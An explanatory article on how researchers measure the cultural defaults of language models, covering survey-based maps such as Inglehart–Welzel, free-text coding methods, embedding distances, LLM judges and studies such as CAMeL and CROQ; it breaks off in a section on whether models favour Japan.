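# Measuring the cultural defaults of language models in stories, advice and other free text

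## What is a cultural default, and what do questionnaires say about it?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to a written request, or prompt. People ask these models for stories, advice and recommendations, often without saying where they live or what their families expect of them. The model then has to fill in the missing details. Researchers who study cultural bias in language models try to establish what the models fill in and whose habits and values it resembles. Much of the early work gave models questionnaires that social scientists had written for people.

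The request "My parents want me to turn down a job abroad. What should I do?" is an unmarked prompt, meaning that it names no country, nationality or culture. A reply that opens with what the user wants from a career treats the decision as the user's own and the parents as people who deserve a kind explanation, while one that opens with who will look after the parents in ten years treats it as a decision for the household. Any reply has to take some position on whether an adult child owes parents obedience or only courtesy, and on whether open disagreement with them is acceptable. Neutrality is hard because a list of considerations has to put one of them first, and a refusal to take sides usually ends by handing the choice back to the user, which is itself a view about who should choose. Replies may also make smaller assumptions, such as a salary in dollars, a session with a therapist or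 a flight home for Christmas.

A cultural default is what a model assumes or favours when the prompt contains no sign of a culture. Default settings are the places, names, foods and customs that a model supplies unasked, such as the dollars, the therapist and the Christmas flight. A default norm is the view of how people should live that underlies a piece of advice or a plot, such as the view that an adult may overrule parents about a career. Settings and norms can reflect different cultures. For example, a reply could mention Diwali and an uncle in Pune and still advise the user to put the career first.

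A default also differs from what a model knows about a culture. A model may describe filial duty accurately when asked and never raise it otherwise. A default also doesn't show how well the model adapts to a cued prompt, one that signals a culture by naming a country or by its language. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026) tests these distinctions with 304 everyday questions about food, family and leisure, put to six models. Each question came with four equally valid answers from different cultures, drawn from twelve cultures in total. With no cue, British and American answers together made up about 35 percent of the choices, after a correction for how often each culture's answers appeared; an even split would have been about 17 percent. When the prompt gave the user's location, the models chose the matching answer 43 to 57 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. When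 the prompt instead gave a cultural fact about each answer and no location, the overall pattern of choices barely changed, so the extra knowledge had little effect on the default. These results all come from forced-choice questions, where the model must pick a listed option, and that task differs from open-ended generation, where the model writes freely.

### The human surveys

To describe a default as American or collectivist, researchers need a reference, meaning human data to compare it with. Most take it from large cross-national surveys. The World Values Survey asks national samples the same questions about religion, family, politics and trust, in waves several years apart. It has had more than 450,000 respondents in 120 countries since 1981, according to the Policy Institute at King's in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*. The European Values Study shares many of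 the questions, and researchers often merge the two datasets.

The Inglehart–Welzel map, devised by the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel, reduces ten of those questions to two axes. One axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values and reflects how important people consider religion, obedience to authority and traditional family norms. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as tolerance, gender equality and political participation. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) adds that this second axis indicates how far people plan their lives free of obligations to kin, which is close to the difference between the job applicant and the parents.

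Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, surveyed more than 100,000 IBM employees between 1967 and 1973. The later form of his model scores countries on six dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity, uncertainty avoidance, long-term orientation and indulgence. The GLOBE study, which the management scholar Robert House started in the 1990s, surveyed some 17,000 managers in about 60 societies on nine dimensions. The managers described separately how their society is and how it ought to be, and the two sets of answers often differ.

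Individualism–collectivism, the dimension that matters most for family advice, runs from putting personal choice first to putting family and group first. O'Reilly's *Hofstede's Research on National Culture* defines it by whether a person functions mainly as an individual or as part of a group. It overlaps with the self-expression axis but is a different measure. GLOBE splits the dimension into loyalty to one's family or organisation and a society's wider support for collective action, so a country can rank high on one and low on the other.

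### From ten answers to a point on the map

The procedure that later researchers copied comes from Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. The version that the journal PNAS Nexus published in 2024 covers five models from the US company OpenAI, from GPT-3 of 2020 to GPT-4o of May 2024. Each prompt first told the model that it was "an average human being responding to the following survey question". One of the ten questions then asked about greater respect for authority in the near future. The model had to reply 1 if this would be a good thing, 2 if it did not mind, and 3 if it would be a bad thing, and it could give no reasons. The other nine items cover:

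- happiness, trust in other people, signing petitions, the justifiability of homosexuality, and which national goals matter most, which belong mainly to the survival–self-expression axis along with none of the family questions;
- the importance of God, the justifiability of abortion, national pride, and the qualities children should learn at home, which join respect for authority on the traditional–secular axis.

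Turning the answers into a position takes four steps. The researchers code each answer as a number. They standardise it against the human data by subtracting the human mean for that question and dividing by the human standard deviation, so that a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average respondent. Next they multiply the ten standardised answers by two sets of weights and add them up, which yields two scores, PC1 and PC2. The weights come from principal component analysis, a method that finds the combinations of answers along which human respondents differ most. Finally they rescale the scores to the published map:

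x = 1.81 × PC1 + 0.38 (survival to self-expression)

y = 1.61 × PC2 − 0.01 (traditional to secular)

The result is a survey score, here a pair of coordinates. To reduce the influence of any one phrasing, Tao and colleagues repeated the questions with ten descriptions of the respondent ("a typical person", "a world citizen" and so on) and averaged the positions; for GPT-3 they had only one wording. The gap between a model and a country is then the ordinary straight-line distance between two points:

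d = √[(x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²]

The human data consist of 393,536 survey responses, which give usable positions on the map for 107 countries and territories. The axes are computed from people's answers alone, without the model's, and describe how those answers vary together. The two axes account for 39 percent of the variation in the ten answers, so the map is a coarse summary even for people.

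### The GPT result and its successors

Tao and colleagues tested five GPT models. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries and farthest from those of African-Islamic ones. All five models were on the self-expression side. They differed more on the traditional–secular axis, with no trend over time.

| Model | Nearest country (distance) | Farthest country (distance) | Mean distance, no country named | Mean distance, country named | Countries where naming helped |
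|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Finland (0.20) | Jordan (4.10) | 2.42 | 1.57 | 71.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | Netherlands (0.21) | Jordan (4.34) | 2.71 | 1.77 | 81.3% |
| GPT-4 | Australia (0.86) | Jordan (4.19) | 2.69 | 1.65 | 77.6% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | Sweden (0.24) | Jordan (5.14) | 3.35 | 2.83 | 72.6% |

For the columns with a named country, the researchers told the model that it was a person born and living there. This reduced the average gap for every model, including GPT-3, but the remaining error was sizeable. GPT-4o's average gap of 1.57 is about the distance between its own default position and Uruguay. The averages also combine decreases for some countries with increases for others. Telling GPT-4o that it was Jordanian cut its distance from Jordan from 4.10 to 0.36. With no country stated, it answered almost like the average Finn, at a distance of 0.20 from Finland, but telling it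 that it was Finnish raised that distance to 2.43. Resemblance to a country's survey answers is therefore poor evidence that the model has a good picture of that country.

Later studies found the same lean towards self-expression in models from other developers. Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, ran nearly the same procedure on five open-weight (downloadable) models from Meta, Google and OpenAI. The models clustered on the self-expression side, at mean distances of 2.2 to 3.2 from the countries. Adding a sentence giving the respondent's citizenship reduced these distances to between 1.0 and 2.0. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, tested twelve models, several of them Chinese. All ten that answered enough items to be placed on the map fell in the self-expression half,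 though changing only the tone of the prompt could move a model by as much as 2.4 map units. On the other axis, the ten models ranged from clearly traditional to far more secular than GPT-4o. The lean towards self-expression has therefore held up better than the early finding of closeness to particular countries.

Whether the developer's home country matters is less clear. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek gave survey answers closer to those of the United States than to those of China, as OpenAI's models mostly did. Oddly, GPT-4's answers were closer to China's when the prompt was in English and named no country. In *AI models as cultural beings*, Tan, Han and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT and the Chinese model ErnieBot had distinct cultural perspectives. A Chinese origin evidently does not guarantee Chinese survey answers, but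 it may still have some influence.

Naming a country has the strongest effect on the newest models in this line of work. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) compared four models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash) with survey data from 40 countries. Naming the country reduced the mean distance between the models' answers and the survey data from 0.49–0.62 to 0.15–0.24. These figures cannot be compared with those of Tao and colleagues, because the two maps use different units and the tasks differ. Daryani and colleagues asked each model to estimate how a whole population would divide among the answers, which tests what a model knows about a country more than what it favours.

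Their figures also help to interpret any mean distance. On their map, countries lie an average of 0.40 units from the centre, so a model exactly at the centre, with no lean in any direction, would still have a mean distance of about 0.40. No single point can be near both Jordan and Finland, so much of the large distance that these studies report for uncued models is unavoidable. The evidence for a lean is which countries a model is near and which it is far from.

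Tao and colleagues could only speculate about the cause, which they suggested might be the English prompts, the mix of training text or the values of a US-based development team. Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, much of it from the internet. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it further on example requests paired with answers they want it to imitate. In preference training, people or another model compare alternative answers, and developers adjust the model towards the preferred ones. A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. The later stages turn it into an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chatbots. According to *Assessing the Alignment of Large Language Models With Human Values*, the values introduced in those later stages depend on the company,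 because each sets its own priorities and no established principles govern the process.

### Why a survey score may not predict what a model writes

On the questionnaire, the model has to answer as an average human being and give a number without reasons. With the person who has the job offer, it replies as an adviser, in several paragraphs, and can hedge, ask about the parents' health or propose a compromise. A lean that appears when the model must choose between three numbers could disappear in such a reply. Conversely, a model that picks the middle option on authority might still write advice that gives the parents' wishes little weight.

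The ten items also don't cover whether a grown child should follow a parent's wishes about work. The closest item, a list of qualities for children to learn that includes independence and obedience, belongs to the traditional–secular axis. The self-expression axis can stand for autonomy from kin because, among human populations, that autonomy tends to go with trust, tolerance and petition-signing. These attitudes may not go together in a language model. A model could give the most tolerant answer on homosexuality and still advise the applicant to stay near home. The items don't cover default settings at all, so a position on the map gives no information about the names, meals and holidays that a model will put in a story.

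Tao and colleagues cautioned that although people's answers to values surveys correlate with some of their behaviour, the same can't be assumed of a model's answers, and they called for tests on longer text. Eren and colleagues give a similar warning about their own improvements. A shorter distance on the map does not necessarily mean culturally appropriate behaviour in open-ended writing or in a conversation of several turns.

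## How can a cultural lean be read from free text?

Social scientists inferred values from texts long before language models existed. They coded children's books, advertisements, newspaper articles and song lyrics. Psychologists call these cultural products, meaning public, tangible things that carry a society's ideas. Coding a text means assigning it to categories by written rules. An early comparison, which *Culture and Business* reviews, found that American advertisements tended to stress personal success, preference and independence, while Korean ones stressed harmony, the family and benefits to the in-group. Other researchers count words. In American books from 1960 to 2008, "I", "me" and "my" became more frequent and "we" and "our" less so, which *Temporal Changes in Individualism and Their Ramification in Japan* treats as a sign of growing individualism.

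Morling and Lamoreaux (2008), in *Measuring Culture Outside the Head*, pooled studies of cultural products in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many separate results. Western products, most of them American, were more individualistic and less collectivistic than products from Korea, Japan, China and Mexico. Morling and Lamoreaux compared these differences with those Daphna Oyserman and colleagues found in 2002 by pooling self-reports, in which people rate themselves. The differences were larger for cultural products than for self-reports when measured by effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the spread within the groups (Language Log, *How to turn Americans into Asians (or vice versa)*).

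Sources disagree about how weak the questionnaires are. Language Log describes the self-reported differences between Americans and East Asians as moderate to large, but *People quasi-randomly assigned to farm rice are more collectivistic* cites meta-analyses in which self-report scales failed to find an East–West difference in collectivism, and uses other kinds of test for that reason. A common explanation is that people rate their own independence by comparing themselves with their neighbours, which makes national averages more alike. Advertisements avoid that problem, but because they exist to sell, they may show an ideal that few people live by.

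### Stories and questionnaires in the study of motives

A second precedent comes from research on individuals. The American psychologist David McClelland and his colleagues asked people to write stories about pictures of social situations, then scored the stories for motives such as the need for achievement. They also asked them directly how much they wanted to achieve. According to Smith's 1992 handbook, a 1955 study found no correlation between the two scores, and the scores were associated with different behaviour.

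In 1989 McClelland, Richard Koestner and Joel Weinberger reviewed 35 years of this research and argued that the two methods measure different things. According to Illinois State University's *Self-Attributed and Implicit Motives*, they held that stories pick up motives rooted in emotional experience, which sustain behaviour over long periods because people enjoy the activity itself. Questionnaires pick up the values people consciously attribute to themselves, which better predict immediate behaviour in structured situations where social rewards and expectations are clear. The three psychologists also objected to using one name for "two measures that do not correlate with one another".

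Later evidence supports them on the size of the correlation. Köllner and Schultheiss (2014), in *Meta-analytic evidence of low convergence between implicit and explicit measures*, combined 167 correlations from 6,151 people and found an average of 0.13. The two measures therefore share less than 2 percent of their variation (0.13 squared). For the need for power, the correlation was 0.04, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

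A weak correlation does not prove that two things are separate, however. *Relationships between implicit motives, self-attributed motives, and personal goal commitments* points out that unreliable measurement lowers it artificially. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

so with reliabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, a true correlation of 0.60 shows up as only 0.38. Anyone who compares a model's stories with its questionnaire answers faces the same difficulty. A handful of stories is a noisy measure, and noise alone can make the two disagree. The precedent carries over no further than that, because McClelland's explanation rests on human emotional development and gives no reason to credit a language model with hidden motives.

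### From a prompt to a statistic

Studies of model text follow much the same steps: choose the prompts, collect many replies, code them, choose a reference and compute a statistic.

Writing an unmarked prompt takes some care. *Meta-Cultural Competence* (2025) derived 25 unmarked questions from 125 existing ones by deleting the country names. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025) used the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential {demonym} story", filling in the nationality for 236 countries and leaving it out for a further set of stories. Without the word "potential", the model usually wrote in the language of the country instead of English. Base models also need a few sample questions and answers to show them the format. *Location Not Found* (2026) used samples about arithmetic, oceans and planets to avoid hinting at any particular place.

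A prompt can cue a culture through its language, the country it names, or both. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) separates the two cues by varying the language and adding or omitting a sentence such as "I am from India". If a Hindi prompt and an English prompt both contain that sentence, any difference between the replies comes from the language.

Researchers need to sample repeatedly because a model normally picks each next word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If 70 percent of a model's stories take place in the United States, the margin of error on that share is about 13 percentage points either way with 50 stories and about 4 with 500. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* uses temperature 0, at which the model always takes the most probable word. This makes a study easier to repeat, but it yields only one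 reply per prompt and so doesn't show how much replies vary. Researchers also need to vary the phrasing of a prompt, because taking more samples of the same prompt doesn't correct for the effects of its wording.

### Three comparisons

Researchers have compared free text with three kinds of reference data, and the meaning of the final number depends on which kind they used.

| Free text compared with | What it can show | Main weakness |
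|---|---|---|
| the same model's survey answers | whether the model leans the same way in both formats | agreement does not reveal whose values they are |
| human survey data | which population's stated values the text resembles most | people describe their own views, while the model advises or invents |
| human writing | whether people from a culture write differently when given the same task | comparable texts are scarce, and writers are not a national sample |

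Suppose a model's replies to the applicant whose parents oppose a job abroad mostly favour going. Comparing those replies with the model's own questionnaire answers tests its consistency. Low agreement would resemble the result for human motives, but even perfect agreement would not show whether the shared lean is American, Finnish or that of no particular culture.

To compare a model's replies with human surveys, researchers first have to score the replies on the survey's items, because the distances that Eren and colleagues computed need coordinates. Even then, survey respondents are stating beliefs while the model is giving advice. An Indian mother who tells an interviewer that children should obey might still encourage somebody else's daughter to take the job. A gap between the replies and Indian survey data could therefore reflect the difference between advice and belief. Comparing the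 replies with advice written by people in India avoids this problem. But most of the human advice available in bulk comes from columnists and forum users, who may be younger, richer or more urban than other people in their country.

### Counting places and things

Places and objects are the simplest things to code. In *MAKIEVAL*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025) automated this coding for seven models, 13 languages and six topics: food, drinks, clothing, books, music and transport. The unmarked food prompt is a request for "a short text (around 50 words) about a person having dinner". An explicit version adds the person's country, and an implicit one gives the person a typical name, such as Juan. Each model answered each prompt 500 times.

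GPT-4o-mini then picked out items such as dishes, book titles and garments, and labelled each one as specific (Kung Pao chicken) or general (stir-fry). A program looked them up in Wikidata, a public database that gives every entry an identifying number and often a country of origin. Peking duck has the same number in English and in Chinese, so the researchers could compare languages without translating anything. Some words are ambiguous, such as "lemon", which may be a fruit or a film. For these, the program followed Wikidata's "instance of" and "subclass of" links up through broader categories, and kept an entry only if some path reached a suitable category such as food.

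Zhao and colleagues computed four measures from the matched entries:

- granularity, the share of specific labels;
- diversity, the number of different entries;
- culture specificity, the share of entries that come from the country in question;
- consensus, the number of entries that appear in both of two languages divided by the number that appear in either.

Diversity can be very low. When the English prompt called for an American with a favourite book, the book was *To Kill a Mockingbird* in 499 of one model's 500 texts.

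Native speakers checked the extraction in four languages. It found at least 97 percent of the items it should have, and 86 to 91 percent of what it listed was correct. A typical mistake was listing cutlery as food. The Wikidata lookup found no match for 26 to 36 percent of the items, depending on the topic, and many of these were books, songs or dishes that the models had made up.

Country of origin is also a crude guide to a default. When Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, responded to unmarked English prompts, 3.8 percent of its entries came from Italy and 0.4 percent from the United States. This doesn't make its default Italian, because spaghetti presumably counts as Italian wherever the diner lives, and it is an ordinary meal in the United States too. Only about 5 percent of the entries came from any of the 19 countries in the study. Zhao and colleagues did not design the method to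 measure values, so it covers default settings but not default norms.

When the answers do name countries, researchers need a way to summarise how concentrated they are. One is normalised entropy, which is 0 if every answer names the same country and 1 if the answers divide evenly:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + … + pₖ log₂ pₖ) / log₂ k

Here p₁ to pₖ are the shares of the k countries. Suppose 100 answers split 70, 10, 10 and 10 over four countries. The largest share contributes 0.7 × 0.515 = 0.36 and each of the others 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.33, for a total of 1.36. Dividing by log₂ 4 = 2 gives 0.68. An even split gives 2/2 = 1.

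The score is the same whether the 70 answers name the United States or Japan, so researchers have to report the leading country separately. The score also depends on k, the number of countries on the list. If the list had included 20 countries, 16 of them with no answers, the same replies would score 0.31. A score of 1 is not obviously the right target either, because an even split would give Iceland as many answers as India.

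*Meta-Cultural Competence* applies entropy to the probabilities that a model assigns to the options of a forced-choice question. A model that takes account of cultural variation should spread its probability widely when the question names no country and narrow it when the question names one. Llama 3.1 8B did not always do so, and on some questions its probabilities reflected little cultural variation for any of the five countries tested. High entropy is ambiguous, because a model that is guessing also spreads its probability widely.

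### Measuring the distance between texts

Two replies can differ in outlook even if neither names a place or dish, so some researchers compare whole texts. An embedding model converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how far apart two lists are is cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them when they are treated as vectors. It is 0 when the vectors point in the same direction and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

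*Metaphors We Compute By* (Chang, Qu and Li, 2026) used embeddings to compare 600 metaphors from Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The model completed sentences such as "Time is like …" for five concepts: time, death, success, family and freedom. It completed each sentence 20 times for each of five countries (the United States, Japan, China, India and Brazil) and 20 times with no country named. All the metaphors were in English. For each concept, Chang and colleagues averaged the 20 embeddings in each condition, then checked whether the average with no country named was closer to the American average than to each of the other four.

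Some difference in distance will always appear by chance, so they used a permutation test. For India, such a test can run as follows:

1. Compute the distance from the unmarked texts to the Indian ones, minus the distance to the American ones. A positive result means that the unmarked texts are closer to the American ones.
2. Pool the 20 Indian and 20 American texts and deal them at random into two groups of 20.
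3. Compute the same difference for the shuffled groups.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference at least as large as the real one.

If the country labels made no difference, the result with the real labels would look like a typical result with shuffled labels. The test needs no assumption about how embeddings are distributed, which is a large part of its appeal.

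Six of the 20 comparisons placed the unmarked metaphors significantly closer to the American ones, two placed them significantly closer to another country's, and 12 showed no significant difference. At the 5 percent level, 20 comparisons should produce about one false positive in each direction. Five of the six American results also passed a 1 percent threshold, and neither of the two opposite results did. The unmarked metaphors therefore seem to lean American, but only for time and death. They showed no lean for family, the concept closest to the applicant's problem.

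Another complication is that the American and Indian texts here reflect the model's own idea of those countries. In the Indian condition, 17 of the 20 metaphors for death involved a clay pot that shatters and releases its air into the sky. The unmarked texts may be far from the Indian ones because the country's name triggers one stock image, in which case the distance would reflect the cue more than the model's default. Embedding distance also does not show what has changed, so it cannot distinguish a more collectivist text from one that mentions pottery more often.

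Using the same subject matter in every condition removes some of the noise. In *Culturally uneven urban perception in large language models* (2026), three models described the same 3,000 images under eight prompt conditions, producing 72,000 texts. The researchers could then measure how far each cultural identity in the prompt moved a description away from the neutral one.

### Classifiers and value resonance

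To name the difference, researchers need a coder that recognises categories. A trained classifier learns them from labelled examples, but it may learn the wrong features. In *Characterizing Cultural Localization in AI-Generated Stories* (2026), a classifier identified a story's nationality almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance once the researchers masked the 11 percent of words most tied to a culture.

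*Assessing LLMs for Moral Value Pluralism* (Benkler, Mosaphir and colleagues, 2023) measures values directly. It adapts a type of classifier that labels whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The adapted version scores a passage 1 if it resonates with a statement of value, −1 if it conflicts with the statement and 0 if it is neutral. The statements come from the five items on the traditional–secular axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map, and all are worded so that agreement is the traditional answer, for example "God is very important in my life". Each statement is given its item's weight in the human data: 0.70 for God, 0.61 each for children's qualities and abortion, 0.60 for national pride and 0.51 for respect for authority.

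Each statement also has an opposite, such as "God is irrelevant to my life". If r is a passage's score on a traditional statement, r′ its score on the opposite and w the weight, the position on the axis is

score = −½ × the sum of w × (r − r′) over the five items

with negative values for traditional text and a range from −3.03 to 3.03. The opposites are there to handle moderate views. "God is moderately important to me" conflicts with both extreme statements, so r and r′ are both −1 and cancel out. With the traditional statement alone, the same sentence would have counted as 0.70 points towards the secular end.

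Benkler and colleagues collected 56,400 answers from text-davinci-003, a 2022 OpenAI model, which they told to answer as people of various ages, sexes and eight nationalities. For the main analysis, they used its answers to an open question about its fundamental beliefs. These answers were more traditional than the World Values Survey data for nearly every group. The errors were largest for Japan, the Czech Republic and Germany, the most secular of the eight countries.

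They nevertheless concluded that the model was biased towards "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. Their main evidence was that its scores explained 80 percent of the variation between age and sex groups in the United States but only 1 percent in Nigeria. This shows where the model predicted group differences well, but not whose values its text expressed. The typical error for Nigeria was half that for the United States (0.31 against 0.62).

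Some of the tilt toward traditional values may come from the coding. People asked what they live by are more likely to mention their faith than their lack of it. A passage that doesn't mention God is scored as neutral, whereas survey respondents had to answer every item. The prompts also assigned a nationality, so the study tested how the model portrays someone of that nationality rather than its cultural default.

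### How reliable is an LLM judge?

Most recent studies replace the purpose-built classifier with an LLM judge, a general model that scores the text using a rubric, a written description of what each score means. A rubric for the applicant's case might give 1 to a reply that leaves the decision to the family and 5 to one that leaves it to the applicant alone. LLM-GLOBE uses a jury of several models to score each text. Other projects compile a codebook of value codes, then compare whole distributions with a technique called optimal transport.

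Before trusting a judge, researchers compare it with human readers or with a second judge. The plain percentage of agreement can mislead when one label dominates, which is exactly what happens when a model has a strong lean. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two judges each call 90 of 100 replies individualist and agree on 88 of the 100. If they assigned labels at random at the same rates, they would be expected to agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent. Kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.33, a poor result despite the 88 percent agreement. A high kappa between two models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes.

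Liu, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Grasp Implicit Cultural Values?*, used GPT-4o to check whether stories contained the intended values. On 50 samples, its kappa with human readers was 0.66. When GPT-4o consistently marked a value as present, people agreed 98.2 percent of the time, but that figure excludes every case in which it marked the value as missing.

Their benchmark, CQ-Bench, tests whether models can recognise values that nobody in a text states outright, and an LLM judge of cultural defaults needs the same skill. GPT-4o-mini wrote conversations among four or five characters and worked in values from the World Values Survey and a related collection. Further passes removed lines that were too blunt. A character who first remarked that vote-buying seems to be the norm ended up mentioning only the rumours one hears around elections. The models then had three tasks:

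| Task | Three human readers | GPT-4o-mini | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the attitude that a story expresses to a given statement | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Pick the story's values from a list of 15 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Name the values with no list | – | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.74 |

A score of 1 is perfect in every row. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may well do better. Many of the mistakes on attitudes were about degree, such as choosing "neither agree nor disagree" for a character who agreed. When Liu and colleagues merged neighbouring options, DeepSeek-R1's score rose from 0.64 to 0.84. A judge is therefore probably more reliable at identifying which way a reply leans than at choosing between a 4 and a 5.

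The models had the most trouble with religious values. If this is true of judges in general, they will tend to undercount religious values, and text will look more secular than it is.

The task without a list is the closest to real coding, but its scoring is lenient. Models could name up to ten values, and Liu and colleagues counted only how many of the intended ones appeared, with half a point for a vague match. Wrong guesses did not lower the score, but they would matter a great deal in a study of defaults. A judge that found "personal autonomy" in every reply would never miss a real case, but it would make every model look individualist.

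GPT-4o also did this scoring, and its agreement with people on 25 stories was 0.86. But the answer key consists of values that one model wrote into the text and another confirmed, and human readers did not find them easy to spot. On the attitude task, some people were about 80 percent accurate and others were closer to 50.

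## What do models assume and recommend when a prompt names no place?

Studies from 2023 and 2024 reported that models lean towards Western food, music and names when they write freely. A larger study in 2026 told models to pick a place, and they picked Japan most often, excluding countries where the prompt's language is spoken. These findings can both be true because a model may offer one country as an example of a culture while treating another country's habits as ordinary.

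### Early evidence of a Western default

In *CULTURE-GEN*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B complete sentences about a neighbour, such as "For dinner, my neighbor probably likes to eat". The sentences covered eight topics, including food, music, clothing, exercise and the picture on the neighbour's front door. Each model completed each sentence 100 times with no nationality given, and 100 times for each of 110 countries and regions after an added line such as "My neighbor is Algerian". They then counted how many items from the completions with no nationality also appeared for each country. In GPT-4 and Mistral 7B, the overlap was highest for western European, English-speaking and Nordic countries.

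As with the Gemini metaphors, this measure compares a model's answers for an unmarked person with what the same model writes for each nationality. If a model gives pasta to both the unmarked neighbour and the Norwegian one, that counts as overlap with Norway. The overlap therefore shows which nationalities don't change the dish a model gives, which is a reasonable way to look for a default.

The wording of the completions supports the same conclusion. When GPT-4 described clothing, nearly every completion for the African-Islamic, Central Asian and South Asian countries contained the word "traditional" or the name of the culture. Such markers were much rarer for English-speaking and Nordic countries. The models also explained some items in brackets, as in "harira (a rich lentil soup)", and did this least for English-speaking, western European and East Asian countries. Explaining a dish implies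 that the reader doesn't know it, which is an assumption about where the reader lives, though it may be a fair guess about someone who writes in English.

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, tested models in Arabic. Their dataset, CAMeL, has 628 prompts adapted from posts on Twitter/X, each with a gap. The context is clearly Arab in 250 of them and neutral in the other 378. To fill the gaps, they collected 20,368 names, dishes, drinks, places and other items, which they classed as Arab or Western. For each prompt they paired Arab items with Western ones and recorded the share of pairs in which the model gave the Western item the higher probability.

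In Arab contexts this share should be close to zero. Across 16 models it was mostly between 40 and 60 percent, about the same as for the neutral prompts. One prompt mentioned Islamic prayer and then going for a drink, and models completed it with alcohol. The share was high even for models trained only on Arabic text, possibly because much Arabic text, especially Wikipedia, discusses Western subjects.

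Most of the models scored close to 50 percent on neutral prompts, which means they had almost no preference, though Naous and colleagues describe this as a default to Western culture. An Arabic speaker would presumably mention Arab dishes more often than Western ones, and by that standard an even split is too Western. The finding that an Arab context made so little difference is firmer, so CAMeL is better evidence of poor adaptation to a cue than of a strong default.

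### Told to choose a place, models often choose Japan

For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions, 20 on each of 66 subjects from mythology to employment, and translated them from English into 23 other languages. They call the set CROQ (Culture-Related Open Questions). One question asks what values shape family life "in region/place", followed by the instruction "Be brief. Choose yourself the place." A model that answers in general terms is therefore ignoring the instruction.

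Eight models from 2024 and 2025 answered all the questions in all 24 languages. GPT-4o mini then listed up to five countries or regions for each reply. The researchers checked 264 of its lists, in English, Spanish, Catalan and Basque, and found 98 percent of them correct.

Most references were to countries where the prompt's language is official, such as Germany for German. The table gives that share for each model, followed by the number of times the model named Japan and the United States in other languages.

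| Model | Share for countries of the prompt's language | Japan (without Japanese prompts) | United States (without English prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
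| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

Five models named Japan most often, GPT-4o mini and Command R named the United States most often, and the two countries tied for first with Gemini. India, China and France came next overall. The developer's home country doesn't explain the pattern. Qwen comes from the Chinese company Alibaba, yet when prompted in languages other than Chinese, it named China only 434 times, less than a quarter as often as Japan.

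The ranking of countries varied somewhat with the subject of the question. The United States overtook Japan on geography and the economy, and Japan fell to third or fourth place on politics and history. Greece stood out for beliefs, China for politics and France for history, and South Korea came third for media and entertainment. These seem to be the countries a general reader would associate with each subject.

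Language made a larger difference. Countries where the prompt's language is spoken received 83 percent of references in Assamese and 79 percent in Bengali, but only 48 percent in Chinese, 36 percent in Russian and 31 percent in English. On average, a model named 157 different places in English and 38 in Amharic. Across the 24 languages, models named more places in those with more text on the web (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean the two orders match exactly). English prompts therefore leave the most room for foreign examples.

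Tan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, also found that replies tend to lean towards the home region of the prompt's language. They asked models 100 everyday questions in Chinese about food, festivals, manners and habits, without naming a culture. Depending on the prompting method, 38 to 48 percent of the replies leaned East Asian and 8 to 14 percent leaned Western. The exact shares are not very reliable, because LLM judges disagreed widely about what counts as a lean. When eight judges rated GPT-4o's replies to the Chinese questions, the share they rated as having no lean ranged from 20 to 99 percent.

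### Does the Japan result contradict a Western default?

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues present their result as contrary to earlier work on cultural bias, but their ranking excludes mentions of any country where the prompt's language is official. For English prompts, those countries include the United States, Britain and India. Japan's total therefore includes 2,893 mentions from English prompts, while the American total excludes the 2,028 mentions of the United States from the same prompts.

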